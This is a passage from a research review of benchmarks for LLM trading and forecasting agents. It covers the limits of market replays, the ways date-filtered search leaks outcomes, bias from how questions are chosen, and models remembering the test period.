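The main weakness of a replay is that the other traders can't respond to the agent. Suppose the agent buys all 50 contracts on offer at 61 cents. On a real exchange, other sellers might then raise their prices because they suspect the buyer knows something, or offer more contracts at 61 cents because they think the price is now too high. In the replay, they do whatever they did on the original day, when nobody made that purchase.

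The next snapshot may show the 50 contracts at 61 cents again, because nobody bought them in the record. Unless the simulator tracks what the agent has taken, the agent can buy the same offer at every call. It could build up a large position at a price that would have been available for only 50 contracts in a real market.

*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) says that a replay is perfect if the agent places no orders, and reasonable if its orders are too small to affect other traders much. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) explains that the more the agent trades, the further the simulated book moves from the one in which the recorded traders placed their orders. This divergence probably had little effect on the model's results in PredictionMarketBench, because the model traded only three or four contracts per order on average. But a profit from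 such small trades wouldn't show that the same strategy works with $100,000.

Researchers can instead simulate the other traders. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) compared a replay with a simulated market of simple trading programs by placing one large order in each. In the simulated market, the programs reacted and prices settled at a new level, which the replay could not reproduce. But the result depends on how the researchers programmed the traders. They also can't use a real market to check which simulation is right, because nobody can see what would have happened without the order.

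Records of past trades don't contain enough information to predict how a market will move after a trader acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make this prediction, using 79 million orders reconstructed from the blockchain trade records of 4,176 Polymarket markets. The records show who traded, but not the standing offers or what the traders believed, so they don't show why the same purchase can move the price a lot on one occasion and hardly at all on another.

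Ni and colleagues asked the models whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. In one version, the models saw every order traders placed during that hour. In the other, they saw only one trader's orders, as an agent planning a trade would.

| Model | Correct with everyone's orders (%) | Correct with one trader's orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 65.5 | 60.2 |
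| LightGBM | 68.8 | 61.4 |

LightGBM, a conventional statistical method, did best in both versions. Even with the whole hour's orders, it was wrong almost a third of the time, so the trade records are probably missing much of what moves the price.

Knowing the other traders' orders helped a smaller Qwen model much less when the chosen trader had placed a large order. Ni and colleagues suggest that such an order may itself move the price. If so, a replay leaves out an important effect when its agent trades heavily. But a trader may place a large order in response to news that would have moved the price anyway. The records can't distinguish between the two explanations because they contain no version of the same hour without the order.

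Researchers running a replay can at least report how large each order was compared with the book. If an agent's profit comes mainly from orders that took most of the contracts on offer, the result depends heavily on the assumption that other traders would not have reacted to them.

### From a written idea to a working strategy

*AlphaOpsBench* (2026) uses Polymarket replays to test how well a model turns a written trading idea into a program that trades on its own. One such idea is to buy both Yes and No when together they cost less than $1. The model has to decide details that the idea leaves open, including how much to buy, when to sell and what to do if only one of the two orders fills.

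The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B on 36 controlled tasks, with five attempts per task. 35 of 180 programs passed every check when the model wrote the design and code together, compared with 20 when it wrote the design first. On 24 strategies from real sources, no program had a confirmed pass with either method. In the larger replay experiment, 99% of the scheduled runs finished, but a program can run without errors and still trade a different strategy from the one described.

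The replays used two simulators. One reconstructs the order book. It filled about 26% of orders, and the average return was about −3.5%. The other uses past trades to estimate what was available. It filled more than 95% of orders, and average returns were between 0.6% and 0.8%. The simulators ran different sets of programs over different lengths of time, so the fill rules may not explain the whole difference in returns. Running the same programs through both simulators over the same hours would show how much of the profit depends on orders being easier to fill.

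*AlphaOpsBench* also found that fees can change later trades by leaving less cash for the next order. When the researchers applied Kalshi's 0.07 formula to accounts with $20, the trades changed in one of five order-book replays. With $1,000, they changed in none. Subtracting fees after a test is therefore accurate only if the account had enough cash to pay them and still make the same trades.

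## Replaying dated news and posts to forecasting agents

The language model in PredictionMarketBench saw recorded prices but no news. Other tests recreate the news instead. The agent researches a past event using only documents from before a chosen date, then gives a probability. It places no orders, so these tests measure only its forecasts. Most of them compare that probability with the price of the matching event contract at the time.

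### An archive that stops at a chosen date

The safest design uses a frozen archive, a set of timestamped copies of documents that nobody changes afterwards. The agent's search tool returns only documents dated on or before the simulated date, and the agent has no other access to the internet.

Ye and colleagues' Hindcast uses an archive of 220,943 Reddit posts and 18,094,365 comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The agent can search the posts, open the comments under one, or list what its author wrote earlier. All of these tools apply the same date limit, because filtering only the search would still let the agent read comments written after the limit on posts written before it.

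*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) lets agents read news files with ordinary computer commands, which gives them more ways to reach later information. To prevent this, its software adds one day's articles at a time to a folder the agent can open, and blocks all network connections except the one to the model's provider.

A news page can have several dates, and the one an archive uses determines when an agent can see the page. For example, a website might publish an article on April 1 and add the outcome of the event on April 8, and a crawler might copy the page on April 10, with the outcome included. If the archive dates this copy April 1, an agent whose simulated date is April 5 can read the answer. If the archive uses the crawl date, the agent can't see the page until April 10, which prevents the leak but hides the original article for nine days.

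*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects forecasts, dates pages by when they were crawled. The dates listed on the pages in its archive ranged from 1995 to 2029. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the publication date for 58.6% of its articles, the date of the last change for 28.3%, and the crawl date for the remaining 13.1%. The team also has a language model read the 15 most relevant articles for each event, and drops the event if the model flags any of them as revealing the outcome. Leaks in other articles would remain.

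The rules for choosing documents can also leak information from after the cutoff. Hindcast keeps only posts and comments with a score of at least 5 from readers' votes. A post written an hour before the cutoff probably collected most of its votes afterwards, perhaps because it had turned out to be right. This is probably a small effect, since it is limited to the last posts before each cutoff.

### What gets past a date filter

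A live search engine reaches far more pages than an archive, and many researchers have relied on its date filter to hide pages published after the date being replayed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain why the filter fails. Websites update pages without changing the date, old articles have new sidebars and comments, and the search engine may lack a reliable record of when a page first appeared. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize.

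In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each, with Google's date filter set to the day the question opened. A third of the pages contained information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, these figures were 81% and 55%.

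One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2017 missile database that its owners had kept updating through 2023, and a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. A page can also leak the answer without mentioning the event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

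El Lahib and colleagues then asked the model gpt-oss-120b to forecast 93 questions from 2025, with and without pages to read. Its Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues or the answer. An agent using date-filtered search would probably gain less from leaks, because it would see clean and leaking pages together and because the test used only questions for which a page had given the answer away.

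Older questions leaked more, because their pages had more time to change. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. But recent cutoffs can leak too. Goel and colleagues tried the Brave search engine in an early version of FutureSim, with the simulated date set to January 30, 2026. Brave returned a fan-site page dated January 9 that listed the medallists of an Olympic ski race held on February 8.

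Later events also affect the order of search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with the results limited to dates before 2020 and got an article on how the Electoral College works. The date became closely linked with American politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic. An agent can therefore learn from the ranking what will matter later, even though the pages themselves may be old.

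Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple word-matching search or an older search model. FutureSim's search model finished training in mid-2025, before the test period. FABench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ranks documents in its archive by word matches and calculates how common each word is using only documents from before the cutoff.

FABench also searches the live web, but another language model reviews each page before it reaches the agent. The reviewing model isn't given the question or the answer and judges only whether the text was public by the cutoff. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Agentic Time Machine, a benchmark whose filter is given the answer. That filter once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast turned out to be right.

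The reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages in the runs that used only web search. Wang and colleagues also ran a cheap and a more careful version of the review on 3,087 pages. The cheap version passed 14 pages that the careful one judged to reveal later information. At that rate, about 1,400 such pages out of the 302,561 would have reached the agents, spread over roughly 2,300 forecasts, though many of those pages probably didn't contain the answer.

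Even a perfect filter can make the test easier. Suppose an article predicted that a candidate would win, and its editors later added that she had lost. The filter removes the page because it now reveals the result, but a forecaster at the time would have read the original version and perhaps believed it. Paleka and colleagues point out that the agent then avoids a misleading article and looks more accurate than it would have been at the time.

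### Questions chosen with hindsight

The choice of questions can reveal answers even if no document does. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher using the question in a 2025 test already knows the answer, it must be no.

They found this problem in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend keeping a question only if researchers could now confirm its answer, whichever of the possible answers was correct.

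Questions that researchers write from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset of such questions asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use such shortcuts to answer more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. They concede that they have no proof such flaws inflated any published result.

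### Hindcast and the choice of markets

Hindcast tests nine small and medium-sized open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 216 resolved Polymarket contracts. Each model forecasts every contract once from its own knowledge and once after up to three rounds of searching Reddit. Ye and colleagues repeat the whole test five times. The table shows the average Brier scores.

| Model | Without Reddit | With Reddit |
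|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |

Reddit posts helped eight of the nine models. The last three models in the table still scored worse than 0.25, the score a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

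Ye and colleagues chose contracts in a way that favours the searching agent. For each of 3,427 resolved contracts, Qwen3-32B searched the archive and rated how well the archive supported the actual outcome. They kept only contracts with a "strong" rating. If Reddit users expected one team to win and the other team won, they probably excluded the contract. An agent that relies on Reddit posts will therefore do better on this set than on Polymarket as a whole.

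Qwen3-32B, which did the rating, also had the largest percentage improvement from searching, at 23%, compared with 22% for Llama-3.2-3B. When Qwen3-32B forecast the same 216 contracts without access to the outcomes, it found strong evidence for only about 100 of them. It apparently rated the evidence as stronger when it had them.

Ye and colleagues also chose contracts so that about half resolved to Yes, although only 17% of the original 3,427 did. A forecaster who knew that rate and said 17% every time would score about 0.14 on the original contracts but a worse 0.35 on the test. The test therefore penalises models for forecasts that correctly reflect how rarely the original contracts resolved to Yes.

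The searching agent and the model without Reddit also get different instructions. The searching agent's instructions are to choose a starting probability from one of five categories, such as 5–20% for a narrow numerical range, and then adjust it for the evidence. The model without Reddit gets only a short request for a probability, so some of the improvement may come from the better instructions.

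One result fits that explanation. When Qwen3-8B read posts from only the first quarter of a contract's life, it scored 0.216, almost the same as the 0.215 it scored with posts up to the end. Ye and colleagues conclude that early posts contain most of the useful evidence. But accuracy rose most on contracts where the agents found strong evidence, which suggests that Reddit itself helped. Giving both versions the same instructions would settle the question.

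Searching helped most with sports, awards and commodity prices, and hurt most with entertainment. Most of the entertainment contracts were on whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved to No. A model without access to Reddit usually predicted No, while the searching agents found fans praising the song and treated their enthusiasm as evidence that it would reach number one.

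Ye and colleagues set out to compare each forecast with the market price at the same moment, but they report no Brier score for the market, so Hindcast doesn't show whether any of the nine models could beat the price.

### News at fixed dates

Forecast-Dojo covers 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026 and asks for forecasts on several dates in each event's life, or 797 forecasts per run. Its tools let agents search 18.8 million news articles, read them in full and run calculations. Twelve models made every forecast four times in each of three conditions: without tools, with tools, and with tools plus a notebook carried from one date to the next.

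Most of the events have more than two possible outcomes, so Ye, Wang and colleagues use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. Tools improved the scores of all 12 models. GPT-5.5's, for example, fell from 0.698 to 0.564. The best model score was 0.546, by GPT-5.6 Sol with the notebook, which is about four-fifths of the way from the equal-probability score to the market's 0.498.

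Tools helped the agents in Forecast-Dojo, but clean pages made almost no difference to the model that El Lahib and colleagues tested. That model received about 73 pages per question in one batch, whereas the Forecast-Dojo agents could choose each search after reading the results of the last. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 was about twice as accurate when it could search freely as when it received the results of a single search.

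Several of the design choices affect the market's score. Ye, Wang and colleagues drop an event if the market was nearly certain of the true outcome throughout, which they measure by averaging

−log(market probability of the true outcome)

over the days with enough trading. An average below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%, rules the event out. This handicaps the market by removing events on which it would have scored almost perfectly.

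Another rule favours the market by removing events whose price moved little in total, unless the price moved clearly towards the outcome that occurred. The two rules together removed 45 of 423 events. Even if all 45 had been near-certainties, keeping them would have improved the market's average score by only about a tenth.

The timing also favours the agents. On each forecast date, an agent can read articles from the whole day, but the market's forecast is its average price over that day. Suppose a candidate withdraws at 18:00 and the price of her contract falls from 60 cents to 10. The market's forecast for that day is about 47 cents, but the agent may have read about the withdrawal. This probably happens fairly often, because the test favours dates when the price moved a lot.

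The market still outperformed the agents, but its prices may have reflected information that wasn't in the news archive. Ye, Wang and colleagues don't show the agents the market price, but the agents may have learned something about the market's forecast from news articles, which sometimes quote betting odds. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can match human forecasters by copying them, and they propose showing models the market price and measuring how much the models improve on it.

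The market's lead over the agents grew over time. Between the first and last third of an event's life, the average score of the agents without a notebook improved from 0.670 to 0.606, while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438. The agents' forecasts improved about ten times as much between dates with a lot of new evidence as between dates with very little.

The notebook contains the agent's current view, its evidence and its open questions. It improved the scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol improved mainly because it gave fewer unusable answers, which the test counts as equal probabilities. When its answers were usable both with and without the notebook, the scores were almost the same.

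The notebook did lower the cost per forecast, by 8% to 33% (median 24%) for the five models with published prices. GPT-5.5's cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90. The savings were largest when little had happened since the previous date, because the agent didn't have to repeat its research.

### Agents that move the calendar themselves

In FutureSim, the agent decides when each simulated day ends. It starts on December 24, 2025 with 330 open questions, and can search, read and revise its forecasts for as long as it likes before calling a function named next_day. The software then adds the next day's news and reveals the answers to any questions that have been settled. The simulation ends in late March 2026.

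The questions come from Al Jazeera articles, and the agent has to think of the possible answers itself. It can give up to five, with a probability for each. The score is

1 − Σ (p − outcome)²,

summed over the agent's answers and the correct one, where the outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. An agent that gives no forecast scores 0. One that puts 60% on the right answer and 30% on a wrong one scores 0.75, and one that puts everything on a wrong answer scores −1.

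GPT-5.5 did best, ranking the correct answer first for about 25% of the questions. Several open-weight models had negative scores in their standard software, so they would have scored higher by not answering. Accuracy was low partly because Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could answer confidently from pages before June 2025. They also removed questions that models couldn't answer even with full web access in April 2026.

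Making questions from news reports may also have lowered some scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro often predicted that nothing would happen, with answers such as "no new appointment". That can be a sensible forecast in December, but Al Jazeera is much more likely to write about an appointment than about the lack of one. The test may therefore penalise cautious forecasts that would often be right if the questions weren't drawn from the news.

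Letting the agent decide when to move to the next day tests whether it returns to the right questions at the right time. In early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then called next_day until the end, hardly revisiting the questions, so Goel and colleagues added instructions encouraging updates. Even then, Qwen3.6 Plus answered only 36.7% of the questions.

To see how much this freedom lowered accuracy, Goel and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 each question separately, one day before the answer became known. It got 31.2% right, compared with 24.8% when it moved through the three months by itself, a difference of about 21 of the 330 questions. In principle, the agent in the simulation could have done the same research on the same day. It may have stuck too closely to its earlier forecasts or failed to give all 330 questions enough attention. It may also have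 had more total computing time when asked each question separately, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

Another experiment suggests that earlier forecasts are part of the problem. Goel and colleagues started every model from Qwen3.6 Plus's poor initial forecasts. No model raised its average score to zero by the end, although some had positive scores when they started from their own forecasts.

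Forecast-Dojo avoids these problems by having every model forecast the same event on the same day with the same articles available, so a difference in scores can't come from one model having checked the news more recently. But the test doesn't show whether a model would check the news when it needed to. A trading agent managing an account on its own also has to decide when to check, so FutureSim is closer to how such an agent would work, though Forecast-Dojo gives a clearer comparison of forecasts.

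The difference in workload may also explain why the two tests got different results on memory. In FutureSim, all three models that Goel and colleagues tested without written notes did worse. GPT-5.5 took about 3,700 steps in a full run, or roughly 11 per question over three months. In Forecast-Dojo, it made about 70 research calls for a single forecast, so an agent without a notebook had enough calls to redo its research from scratch.

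Goel and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's forecasts with Polymarket prices on a few questions. The model's forecasts moved ahead of the price on the Super Bowl winner and the Portuguese presidential runoff, but did much worse on the Grammys and a British by-election. These are too few questions to show whether the model could beat the market in general.

### Early and late in a market's life

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared ten models with the price at five points in the life of 150 Kalshi contracts. Each model forecast every contract with and without web search, which gave 15,000 forecasts in total. They measure skill as

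1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score),

so a positive number means the model beat the price. The table shows the results with search for five of the models.

| Model | Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
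| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the price just after opening, and none did just before closing. Across all five points, every model did worse than the market, with Claude closest at −0.068. The market's lead also grew with time in Forecast-Dojo.

The late figures may make the forecasts look worse than they are. If the market's Brier score just before closing is 0.05, Claude's −0.829 corresponds to a score of about 0.09, which is still good. The models may also have lacked the latest news. In a contract of median length, 89 days, the last forecast comes about 21 hours before the close. The search covers only pages from before that date, while the price reflects what traders have learned by that hour.

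The early advantage is also uncertain. Half of the contracts each had less than about $35,000 in lifetime trading, so an early price may come from only a few trades. Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and with 150 contracts an advantage of this size could be partly luck.

Their search relied on a date filter, and they don't describe a frozen archive or any check for leaks. If their search engine leaked as often as Google and DuckDuckGo did in the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, some models will have seen the answers. A leak is most valuable soon after a contract opens, when the price is still far from $0 or $1, so leaks could produce at least part of the early advantage.

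They can't explain all of it. Without search, GPT-5.2 had a skill of +0.125 just after opening, and search lowered it to +0.085. Search made the forecasts worse in six of the 50 combinations of model and date.

The results by subject leave more room for doubt. All ten models gained most from search on contracts about economic statistics, where it raised skill by 0.96 on average, but seven did worse with search on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, at −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with it. Economic figures are easy to look up, so search could well help even without leaks. But statistics offices and data sites often publish new figures on the same page as old ones, and such pages get past date filters. Lee and colleagues could check for leaks by repeating the forecasts with a frozen archive or by reading the pages their agents found.

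Newer models did better against the market in FABench, which screens its pages. It compares forecasts made as of July 1, 2026 with the Polymarket price just before that date, on 54 questions. All eight models did worse than the market without search. With search, the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, roughly matched it, and the best three scored slightly higher. With so few questions, all from the same day, this lead could easily be chance.

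## What the model remembers of the test period

Even a perfect date filter can't stop a model from remembering outcomes, because the filter controls only what the agent reads, and the outcome is already in the model's weights. Wang tested for this memory by giving GPT-5.6 Luna only a stock's name and a 20-day window in 2022, without prices or news, and asking how the stock moved. The model's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55), which is compatible with no memory.

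Even a vague memory of the test period would be valuable to a trading agent. In 2022 technology shares fell sharply while oil companies rose, and a model that remembers this can rank many large stocks roughly correctly without having memorized individual prices.

Wang also asked the model to forecast the next 20 days from the same data, with and without names. If the model used its memory, the names should have helped, but they made it slightly worse at telling rising stocks from falling ones. Wang concludes that the model remembers the period but doesn't use the memory in this task, and warns that an agent might use it when asked other questions.

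### Testing only after the cutoff

Testing a model only after its training cutoff avoids leaks from its training data but leaves a short test period. Comparing several models shortens it further, because the test has to start after the latest cutoff. Wang's 2026 test period runs from January 2 to November 11. Llama 3.2 3B's training data ends in December 2023, before the period starts, but Claude Haiku 5.5's ends in June 2026. A comparison that avoids both models' training data has to start in July, which leaves less than half the period and increases the uncertainty in an average daily return by about 50%.

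This remedy also relies on dates that vendors state or researchers estimate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude and two Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. They treat questions settled from June 30, 2025 onwards as unknown to all the Claude models, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four: July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. They also list Sonnet 4.6's release as December 2025, a month before its listed cutoff.

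Reported cutoffs for DeepSeek-V3.2 also vary. *OpenPM* gives about July 2025. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an experimental version, gives December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another.

Researchers can check a stated cutoff by looking for the date when a model's forecasts suddenly get worse. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with quarterly Brier scores, which rise as forecasts get worse. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at its stated cutoff of September 2024. DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 in January 2025, which supports the earlier dates for that version.

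### Hiding names and dates

If a test has to use years the models may remember, researchers can disguise the data. Wang's blind runs replace tickers with codes, dates with day numbers, and prices with an index that starts at 100. In the headlines, the software also masks the names of companies and of well-known products and people, and rescales per-share dollar amounts to match the disguised prices.

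Wang compared 43 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same model, period and seed, but the agent could see the stocks' names in only one of them. Returns were 1.3 percentage points higher on average with names. Market beta, the percentage by which an account typically moves when the market moves 1%, was 0.21 higher. The agents had more exposure to the market when they could see the names, but Wang found no sign that they picked better stocks.

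The difference in return is small on average but varies widely between years. The table shows averages of Wang's published results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with six blind and six named runs per period.

| Period | SPY return (%) | Blind return (%) | Named return (%) | Blind beta | Named beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17.2 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | −18.6 | −3.7 | −9.7 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
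| 2026 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The 2022 row is good evidence that the model wasn't trading on its memory. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how stocks moved that year, but when it could see the names and dates, its beta nearly doubled and it lost an extra 6 points. The higher beta explains about 5 of those points. The gain in 2020 could come from remembering the rebound, but holding more stock would have helped even without that memory, because the 56 stocks on Wang's list rose by 40% on average.

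Llama 3.2 3B followed the same pattern, although its guesses in the memory probe barely correlated with the real moves (0.06). When shown names, it did about 7 points worse in 2022 and 5 points better in 2020. This is weak evidence because it traded rarely, but it suggests that familiar names make models more willing to hold stocks even when they don't remember what happened.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, found something similar with KTD-Fin, a replay of 300 large Chinese stocks that gives agents prices and trading volumes but no news. When Step-3.5-Flash could see the real tickers, it justified buying Kweichow Moutai by calling the company a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices or trading volumes. In another version, the prompt listed the stocks but gave no market data, and the model traded when it saw real tickers but held cash when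 codes replaced them.

Three other models, GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, traded ten periods of about 43 days each. Their median returns were between 1.0 and 1.3 points higher with names and dates than without. Memory may have helped, but Claude also traded much more when it couldn't see them. Its annual turnover rose from 21.4 to 73.5 times the value of the account. At KTD-Fin's average cost of 0.1% per trade, the extra trading would have cost about

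(73.5 − 21.4) × 43/252 × 0.1% ≈ 0.9%

per period, which is most of Claude's difference. The other two models' turnover hardly changed, so costs can't explain theirs.

Zhu and colleagues tested the disguise by asking ten models to identify the stock and the date from the masked data. The best models named the stock correctly 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. Even with five guesses at the stock, no model got both the stock and the date right more than 1.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the remaining leakage is negligible.

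Knowing the date alone would be useful, however. GLM-5.1 identified the date to within seven trading days 16.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.7%, compared with 1.9% by chance. In one of the ten test periods, in autumn 2024, the Chinese index rose 24%, and an agent that recognized those weeks could have profited from buying almost any stock. A trading agent also receives new data every day for weeks or months, which gives it more chances to work out the date.

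A crash is probably the easiest clue to the test period. In 2020, SPY lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, a pattern that remains visible when the dates are hidden. Wang's prompt also includes the VIX, an index of expected volatility that closed above 80 in March 2020, and a headline about a lockdown reveals the year even without a company name. Neither Wang nor Zhu and colleagues tested how often models recognize a crash from the price pattern. If a model recognizes the period in a blind run, comparing that run with a named one will understate the effect of memory, because memory affects both.

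The agents in Wang's blind runs didn't trade as if they remembered the rebound. They held 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak and only 14% at the March low.

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system that hides the names of S&P 500 companies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and passes the model's analysis to a separate trading program. BlindTrade gained 32.2% in the first seven months of 2025, compared with 8.5% for SPY. Jeon and Lee concede that they never ran the system with real names, so they can't say what effect hiding them had. They did shuffle the program's stock scores at random, which removed the scores' predictive power, but that would happen whether the scores came from skill or memory.

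BlindTrade's prompts also state the real date, so the model could still recall what the market did next. But memory probably doesn't explain most of the 2025 gain, because Li, Wang and colleagues list the model's cutoff as January 2025. In a separate test on 2024, which the model may remember, BlindTrade gained only 5.8% while SPY gained 23.3%.

### Telling the model to forget

BlindTrade's prompts also tell the model that its knowledge ends on the day before the decision. Hindcast uses a similar instruction for its forecasts without Reddit. The instruction matters little in Hindcast because all nine models predate the test period.

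Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether nine models could follow an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. By their account, 201 had been settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model might know the answers, and 276 had been settled after the latest. Each model answered with and without the instruction, and in each case both with and without written reasoning. If the instruction worked, models given it should have done no better on the older questions than on the newer ones.

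The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars appear so often in the training data that their outcomes are harder to suppress.

Asking for written reasoning as well changed little. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to forecast whether any country would join NATO in 2023. It noted that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the new member and gave a probability of 100%. Such obvious slips were rare. An automated check found no reference to later information in more than 98% of the written reasoning, even though the forecasts still benefited from that information. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to find a memory leak. The three models trained specifically for reasoning referred to later information less often in their explanations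 than the other six, but had larger remaining gaps (0.086 compared with 0.064, without written reasoning).

Li, Wang and colleagues checked whether the newer questions were harder by looking at the forecasts people had made on Metaculus in each question's first two weeks. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for them.

That isn't conclusive for the models, because a forecaster who knows nothing after 2022 has to predict further ahead for a question about 2025 than for one about 2023. Even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would probably do worse on the newer questions. But the longer gap can't explain why the scores of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek got worse at different times, each at the model's own cutoff.

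The real effect may be larger than reported. One question in the newer group is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's listed cutoff is January 2025, so its training data may have included the answer. Any other questions in the wrong group would also make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Training only on older text

The surest way to keep a model from remembering the test period is to train it only on text from before that period. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one with a cutoff in each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them, so a page couldn't contain anything added after that date.

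The models also had to learn to follow instructions without learning about later events. Developers often use a modern model to write the training examples, which may include facts from later years. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write questions and answers using only words from a page of the right year and neutral words such as pronouns and conjunctions.

The resulting models, with 1.3 billion parameters each, are far too weak to run most trading agents. The 2024 model scored 23.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. On a test of following explicit instructions, such as format requirements, it fully complied with only 35% of the prompts. An agent that has to return valid orders hundreds of times needs to be much more reliable.

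The date limit is probably not the main reason for the poor results, since ordinary models of similar size also did badly and the 2013 model scored almost as well as the 2024 one. The larger obstacle is compute, because every cutoff needs its own training run, which takes about 2,000 GPU hours even at this size.

Small models trained only on text up to a set date can still help measure the effect of memory. Yan and colleagues had such models rate 61,290 stock headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral. When each year's headlines went to a model whose training data ended the year before, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. When the model with the 2024 cutoff rated all the headlines, the difference was 33.0 basis points, about 17% more.

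Yan and colleagues also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. They calculate it by fitting

return = β₁f + β₂(b − f),

along with terms for each company and date, where f is the rating from the older model and b the rating from the 2024 model. A positive β₂ is supposed to isolate what the newer model knows about the future. But the equation is the same as

return = (β₁ − β₂)f + β₂b,

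so β₂ is just the weight on the newer model's rating when both are used. Two imperfect models that make different mistakes would usually both deserve some weight, even if neither knew the future. The premium therefore can't be attributed to memory alone. Repeating the calculation with two models that both predate the headlines would show how much of it appears without any look-ahead.

Some models have much earlier cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model trained only on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing but, as the paper acknowledges, limits performance. Ye and colleagues also cite Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter "vintage" model with a 1930 cutoff, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026). Its training data includes nothing about modern markets, which prevents it from recalling their outcomes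 but also leaves it without background on the companies being traded.

### How a replay ages

Wang's 2026 test period falls entirely after the training cutoffs of three of the six models tested, but only partly after those of the other three. Like *StockBench*'s test window, it will become less useful as developers train newer models on text about it.

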